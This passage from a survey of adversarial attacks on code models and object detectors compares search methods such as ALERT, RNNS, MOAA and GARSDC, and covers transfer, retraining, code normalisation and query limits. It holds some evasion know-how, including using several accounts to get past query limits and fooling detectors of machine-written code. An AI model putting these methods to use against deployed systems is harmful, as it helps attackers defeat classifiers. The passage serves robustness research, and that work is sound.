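The query counts overstate AdvSel's efficiency because they leave out the candidates it discards halfway. If half the candidates go through every layer and the other half go through only half the layers, the attack still does 75% of the original computing. Measured run time fell by about 21%, which fits this estimate. A tester who owns the model benefits from this reduction, but an attacker using an ordinary cloud service can't stop the model halfway. Limited to 300 queries, AdvSel raised average success rates by 4.71% to 55.09%.

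Sun and colleagues also tried discarding half of the candidates at random when attacking CodeT5. ALERT's success rate was only 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points lower than with AdvSel's selection. Much of ALERT's search is therefore redundant, and attention adds little to it. Attention matters more for WIR-Random, whose success rate in clone detection was 24.8% with AdvSel and 14.6% with random selection.

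Even with the filter, ALERT used more queries than WIR-Random did without it. WIR-Random was also more successful than ALERT in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But its names are random, so an attacker who needs natural-looking code can't simply replace ALERT with it.

### Changing only the search algorithm

Zhang and colleagues come close to isolating the effect of the search method by giving two attacks built for ordinary text the same candidate variable names as RNNS. One attack uses a particle swarm, and the other, LSH, sorts similar candidates into buckets. All the attacks targeted CodeBERT, and the table gives the average number of queries in brackets. In the Java250 task, the model has to identify which programming problem a Java program solves.

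| Task | RNNS | Particle swarm | LSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.2% (588) | 63.6% (3,945) | 26.6% (322) |
| Authorship | 73.4% (1,030) | 52.3% (4,350) | 19.3% (459) |
| Java250 | 75.1% (816) | 47.3% (5,076) | 31.6% (397) |

The particle swarm used four to seven times as many queries as RNNS and succeeded less often on every task. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pool, which is much larger than the synonym lists the swarm attack normally uses. LSH used few queries but failed on most programs. Neither the swarm nor LSH was designed for code, so a swarm adapted to programs might do better.

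*Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model*, a 2025 benchmark by Wen, Hu and colleagues, reports results more favourable to evolutionary search. It tests every combination of three sources of names and seven search algorithms, on four classification tasks and three models. One source offers random names, another offers names with vectors similar to the original name's, and the third favours names that keep the vector of the whole program similar.

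A genetic algorithm with names from the last source was the most effective single algorithm in seven of the 12 combinations of task and model. This is the best evidence that evolution helps in renaming attacks, although the algorithm did not come first in the other five combinations. The count of wins also doesn't show how large the differences were or how many queries the algorithms used.

Wen and colleagues got their best results by combining RNNS with a genetic algorithm. The combination beat ALERT by up to 22.57%. The two methods probably complement each other. RNNS is good at finding a strong name in a large pool, but it finishes with one variable before moving to the next. A genetic algorithm can change an earlier choice after the other names are in place.

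Sometimes a single change is enough to fool a model, so a search doesn't need to combine several. In one of the benchmark's examples, renaming the variable `count` to `nil` made a model confuse one programming problem with another, so any search that tried this name would have succeeded.

### What full access achieves

One gradient calculation gives an attacker much more information than one query. It shows how a small change to each colour value in the image would affect the attacker's objective, while a query tests only one complete candidate.

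AFOG, the gradient attack by Yahn and colleagues, lowered the mAP of AlignDETR, a detection transformer, by 97% in its version for making objects vanish. GARSDC lowered mAP by 54% to 93% on the six detectors it was tested on. PRFA, which uses no gradients at all, lowered it by 33% on DetectoRS and 63% on ATSS.

These attacks targeted different models, so the gap between their results is only a rough comparison. The noise limit doesn't seem to explain the gap, because Kang and Baek's gradient attack reduced YOLOv3-tiny's mAP50 almost to zero under a stricter limit than GARSDC and PRFA had.

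Access to the model's gradients may help less when attacking code models. Sun and colleagues compared ALERT with CARROT, an attack that uses the victim's gradients, on defect prediction with GraphCodeBERT. CARROT succeeded on 95.59% of programs with 293 queries, and ALERT on 95.56% with 329. A possible reason for the small difference is that a gradient gives a direction in which to move a name's vector, but there may be no real variable name in that direction. However, both success rates are so high that they could not differ much on this task, and a harder one could give a different result.

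### The case for evolution

Like evolutionary search, random walks, beam search and RNNS don't need the victim model's gradients. On object detectors, GARSDC had little or no advantage over the random search method PRFA when both started from one surrogate perturbation.

A better argument for evolutionary search is that a population can escape a local optimum, a candidate that no single edit improves. In the ALERT study, the genetic stage succeeded on some programs where the greedy pass had failed, even though both chose from the same names. But the genetic stage was also allowed many more queries, so the comparison changed both the algorithm and the query limit. A fairer baseline would follow the greedy pass with random combinations of names for the same number of queries.

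That baseline's success would depend on how rare the solutions are. A function with three variables and 30 new names for each has 31³ = 29,791 versions, and ALERT's genetic stage can make up to 960 queries on it. If one version in 200 fools the model, 960 random draws will find one 99% of the time, but if only a single version works, the chance falls to about 3%. Evolution can help in the second case, but only if versions closer to the solution tend to score better.

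Evolutionary search also handles mixed edits easily, because a candidate can be any list of changes, such as renaming and loop rewrites. The evidence for this advantage is fairly good, at least over random search, which Applis and colleagues' genetic algorithm clearly beat against code2vec with the same edits and time limit. But mixed edits do not require a population. Strike combines renaming with structural edits by trying them in a fixed order, and AaceGEN uses attention to choose among them.

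HogVul's comparison of search paths illustrates how tightly each method's solutions cluster, not how many programs each method fools, so it can't establish which method succeeds more often. The test by Zhang and colleagues does measure success, and the swarm had a lower success rate than RNNS on all three tasks. That result doesn't rule out an advantage for HogVul, which adapts its swarm to code and adds structural edits.

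The swarm's tight clustering also weakens the argument that evolutionary search yields many adversarial examples from one run. MOAA is built to return a varied set, but a swarm that has converged may return many copies of nearly the same program. A random search can also collect several examples if it continues after its first success. A fair comparison would give each method the same edits and number of queries, then count how many clearly different programs fool the model. None of the comparisons described here includes that count.

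## Transfer, retraining and defences

An attacker can try an adversarial example on other models, and a developer can use it to retrain the model it fooled. Developers can also make the search harder by rewriting inputs before the model processes them, or by limiting queries and hiding confidence scores.

### Transfer between detectors

Most of the evidence on transfer between detectors comes from perturbations made with gradients. Liang and colleagues prepared such perturbations on three surrogates (Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, GFL with a modified ResNet, and SSD with VGG16) and tested them on nine detectors. They found that the perturbations transferred well between similar backbones. They did not run GARSDC's finished images on a second detector, so the test doesn't show how well evolved examples transfer.

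It does show that optimising a perturbation for longer against one model can make it transfer worse. Perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN were less effective against YOLOX and CentripetalNet when the gradient attack ran for more than about 20 steps. A search that uses thousands of queries on one detector could overfit in the same way.

Transfer also varies a lot between pairs of models, as Cao and colleagues' patch results on different versions of YOLO showed.

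### Transfer between code models

The abstract of *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation* describes MOAA's examples as having "promising transferability", but gives no transfer rate, such as how often a program evolved against CodeBERT also fools GraphCodeBERT.

The rate is probably well below MOAA's success rate on the original victim, because many searches stop as soon as the label changes. In the earlier ALERT example, the attack ended when the victim's confidence in "vulnerable" fell to 0.48. A second model whose confidence fell only to 0.55 would still give the correct label. Mercuri and colleagues aimed for a confidence of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which leaves more room for such differences. The strongest examples on a Pareto front have the same advantage.

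A search guided only by model A's scores can also choose changes that barely affect model B. Suppose that renaming a variable to `queue` lowers A's confidence by 0.20 and B's by 0.15, while renaming it to `p_list` lowers A's by 0.30 and B's by 0.02. The search will choose `p_list`. The more names it tries, the more likely it is to find one that exploits a quirk of A.

An attacker with access to several models could score each candidate by its smallest effect on any of them. `p_list` would then score 0.02 and `queue` 0.15. This takes one query per model for each candidate, but no queries to the real target.

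### From image files to cameras

Liang and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a reason to study attacks on detectors, but they tested GARSDC only on digital images from COCO, so the detector received every altered pixel exactly as the attack had set it. An attacker cannot add faint noise to a real street scene pixel by pixel, and would have to print a pattern or place an object in front of the camera.

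The pattern would then have to keep working as distance, angle and light change. GARSDC's limit allows each pixel to change by at most 0.05. Suppose the pattern makes pixels alternately 0.05 brighter and 0.05 darker, like a chessboard. From twice the distance, each camera pixel covers four pixels of the pattern, two brighter and two darker, so the changes cancel out.

PatchBandit's small trial with printed patches is better evidence of a physical risk, although people could see the patches. GARSDC's results apply more directly to services that accept image files, such as content filters, where the attacker controls every pixel.

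### Retraining on ALERT's examples

Adversarial retraining adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data. Yang and colleagues ran ALERT on the training programs for their three classification tasks and added at most one altered version of each. They used the first version that fooled the victim model or, if the attack failed, the one that lowered the model's confidence most.

They then tested the retrained models on examples that had fooled the old ones, so the old models' accuracy on these was 0%. The table gives the accuracy after retraining. The training data included no examples from MHM, the random walk over variable names.

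| Task and model | On ALERT's examples | On MHM's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, CodeBERT | 88.11% | 80.46% |
| Defect detection, GraphCodeBERT | 89.04% | 80.81% |
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 87.31% | 59.33% |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 91.70% | 48.28% |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 87.36% | 63.89% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 96.21% | 98.72% |

On average, accuracy rose to 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT on ALERT's examples, and to 67.89% and 75.93% on MHM's. Even the MHM test was fairly easy, because MHM used ALERT's list of names. An attack with random names or structural edits would differ more from the training examples.

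Some of these gains also have nothing to do with adversarial training. The test examples came from attacks on the old models, so the experiment partly measures transfer between the old and new models. Many of these examples probably changed the label by only a small margin, so a copy retrained with a different random seed and no adversarial examples would classify some of them correctly. Testing such a copy would show how much the adversarial examples contributed.

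Yang and colleagues did not run ALERT again on the retrained models, which would have shown whether it could find new names that fooled them. They also did not report accuracy on unaltered programs for this experiment, so it is unknown whether retraining made the models less accurate on them.

### Retraining a detector of machine-written code

*Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* does report that drawback. The target model, CodeGPTSensor, classifies a program as written by a person or by a language model. In one example, it classified a Java function as machine-written with 99.99% confidence. Replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop changed the classification to human-written, with 99.90% confidence.

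The study produced CodeGPTSensor+ by retraining CodeGPTSensor on programs generated by MIST, a genetic algorithm that combines renaming with structural edits and selects candidates with NSGA-II.

| Test programs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Java, unaltered | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Java, altered by MIST | 32.5% | 94.4% |
| Python, unaltered | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Python, altered by MIST | 26.0% | 96.9% |

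Retraining did not measurably reduce accuracy on unaltered code. The other measures suggest that the original detector failed differently in the two languages. If "machine-written" is the positive class, its recall on altered Java was 0.065, so it missed nearly all the machine-written programs. On altered Python, its recall was 0.694 and its precision only 0.293. Together with the accuracy of 26%, these figures imply that it labelled almost every human-written program as machine-written. In a university, the Java failure would let cheating students go undetected, and the Python failure would lead to false accusations.

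A further experiment compared training examples from four attacks: ALERT, MOAA, MIST and CODA (which borrows code from other programs). Half the test programs were used for retraining and the other half for testing. Accuracy was usually highest when the training and test examples came from the same attack. Models retrained on examples from ALERT or CODA did worse against MOAA and MIST. Retraining on MIST's examples transferred better to other attacks, and accuracy on MOAA's Python examples reached 96.1% for CodeGPTSensor and 99.3% for GPTSniffer, another detector of machine-written code.

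The difference may simply arise because MOAA and MIST succeeded more often, though the study attributes it to their multi-objective search. They succeeded on 48% to 74% of programs, compared with 6% to 31% for ALERT and CODA. When an attack failed, the study used the altered version that came closest to succeeding, so most of the training examples from ALERT and CODA were programs that the model already classified correctly, and it had less to learn from them. MOAA and MIST are also fairly similar, since both use NSGA-II and take new names from CodeT5. These tests again used examples that had fooled the old models.

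Retraining an object detector on evolved examples would take much more computation. At GARSDC's average of 2,538 queries, making one example for each of 100,000 training images would take about 254 million runs of the detector. A developer has access to the gradients and could instead use 20 gradient steps per image, or two million steps in total. Liang and colleagues did not retrain any detector on GARSDC's images, so they did not measure the benefit or the loss in mAP on clean images.

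### Compressed models and harmless edits

Making a model smaller can also make it less robust. In knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, tested students on two classification tasks, clone detection and vulnerability detection. An earlier method, AVATAR, had compressed these students from 499 MB to 3 MB.

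Panichella used ChatGPT-3.5 to replace the names of functions and their parameters with synonyms, for example `args` with `arguments`. Each test program had one altered version, and its new names were not chosen by a search. A prediction flip occurs when the model gives different labels to the original and the altered version.

The compressed CodeBERT model for clone detection had 172 flips on 4,000 test cases, compared with 32 for the original model. Panichella reports this as a 440% increase and describes the compressed model as four times less robust. This was the largest increase among the four cases. The increase was 155% for clone detection with GraphCodeBERT, and about 11% for vulnerability detection with both models.

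The smaller increases started from a much higher level. In vulnerability detection, the original CodeBERT changed its prediction on 406 of 2,732 programs (15%), while even the compressed clone detector did so on only 4%. A renaming attack on such a vulnerability detector can therefore succeed on some programs without any search.

Panichella's method, MORPH, uses evolutionary search to choose the design of the compressed model. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. MORPH searches for a Pareto front over four objectives: a small model, few prediction flips, little computation per prediction and high accuracy. It evolves 50 designs for 100 generations.

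MORPH trains only a sample of the designs, because training all of them would take about 750 hours. It then fits two statistical models that predict a design's accuracy and prediction flips from its settings. With these predictions, the search takes about 3.5 seconds. MORPH also adds renamed programs to the training data.

The table gives the number of prediction flips for the original models and for students of about 3 MB. The figures for AVATAR and MORPH are medians over repeated runs, and AVATAR's models were trained afresh.

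| Task and model | Original | AVATAR | MORPH without renamed training code | Full MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | 32 | 129.5 | 46 | 34.5 |
| Clone detection, GraphCodeBERT | 45 | 123 | 60.5 | 53 |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | 406 | 444 | 405 | 326 |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | 399 | 423 | 385 | 284 |

MORPH reduced flips by 47% on average compared with AVATAR. It also raised accuracy by more than six percentage points in clone detection but hardly changed it in vulnerability detection. In clone detection, nearly 90% of the reduction in flips remained without the renamed training code, so most of it came from the choice of design. In vulnerability detection, the renamed code accounted for about 70% of the reduction.

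Training on renamed code also helped the original models. In vulnerability detection, CodeBERT's flips fell from 406 to 245 and GraphCodeBERT's from 399 to 214. CodeBERT's accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, while GraphCodeBERT's rose by 1.0. This is further evidence that retraining on altered code need not reduce accuracy much, although the training and test edits came from the same prompt. Panichella did not run a search-based attack on any of the models, so an attacker who tries many names per program might find far more flips.

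### Normalising code before the model reads it

A developer can remove variable names instead of training a model to ignore them. A simple normaliser renames every variable in order of appearance. In the earlier function `sum_valid`, the variables `a`, `n`, `sum` and `i` would become `v0`, `v1`, `v2` and `v3`. If an attacker renames `sum` to `total`, the normaliser still turns it into `v2`, so the model receives the same text as before.

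Converting every renamed version of a program to the same program gives them all the same confidence score and therefore the same fitness, so a renaming attack has no basis for selecting one over another.

Structural edits are harder to undo because each kind needs its own rule. A normaliser can convert every `for` loop into a `while` loop, but it has to handle `continue` correctly. It can delete unused variables, but an attacker can put dead code behind a condition that the normaliser cannot prove is always false. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

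If the normaliser misses an edit, the names it assigns can also change. For example, if it failed to remove the unused variable `limit` from the altered version of `sum_valid`, `limit` would become `v3` and `i` would become `v4`. In a longer function, one inserted line near the top could change the number of every later variable.

*CoDefense* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) normalises both names and structure in code. It applies the same rules to the training data and to each new input, so the model learns from code in the form it will later receive. It was tested against three attacks on three pre-trained models and three tasks, including classification and generation. It stopped an average of 95.33% of attacks across the 27 combinations and took 85.86% less time than adversarial training.

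Two of the three attacks, ALERT and WIR-Random, only rename variables. The third, StyleTransfer, adds dead code and changes the structure. If each combination counts equally, CoDefense must have stopped at least 86% of StyleTransfer's attacks to reach the overall average, even if it stopped every renaming attack. It therefore seems to handle common structural edits fairly well. However, StyleTransfer does not evolve its edits, and an attacker who could query the defended model might use evolutionary search to find edits that the rules miss.

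Tian and colleagues leave out attacks that change what a program does, such as inserting calls to malicious or invented library functions. They assume other checks will catch those.

Removing names discards information that is useful for some tasks. The variable name `password` reveals more about a function than `v3` does, which could matter when a model summarises the function. In authorship attribution, naming habits help identify the author.

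### Query limits and hidden scores

Yang and colleagues point out that querying a remote model many times can be expensive and may look suspicious, and that its operator may prevent frequent queries. The settings of the published attacks indicate how much each would lose:

- ALERT's greedy pass took about 97 queries in the earlier example with three variables. With a limit of 100, it could finish, but the genetic stage would have only three queries left instead of up to 960.
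- EvoAttack tests 16 candidates per generation. A limit of 1,000 queries would end the search after about 62 generations, when it is still changing only four pixels per object at a time.
- GARSDC uses smaller patches as the search continues. With 500 queries, its squares would still have sides of about 44 pixels in a 640 × 480 image, instead of 22. But it would keep its starting perturbations, which cost no queries.

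A per-customer query limit does not stop an attacker who opens several accounts. The service can also look for long runs of nearly identical inputs, which an evolutionary search produces. Normalisation would make these runs easier to detect for code, because versions of a program that differ only in identifier names would become identical.

Hiding confidence scores makes selection harder. EvoAttack could no longer add up confidences, and GARSDC could not calculate its margins.

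Rounding the confidence is a milder measure. In the ALERT example, hiding two occurrences of `buf` separately lowered the confidence from 0.90 to 0.86 and 0.87. All three values round to 0.9 at one decimal place, so those occurrences would seem to have no importance. The larger drop from 0.75 to 0.62 would still appear as a drop from 0.8 to 0.6.

Hiding scores does not stop every attack, since the Evaporate Attack and *AdvCodeGen* work without them. It also withholds information from honest users, who may need the scores to set a detector's threshold or decide which warnings to check first.

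Neither measure helps much against an attacker who evolves an example on an openly available model and then submits it to the target. That attack needs only one query and no confidence score, but it works only if the example transfers to the target.
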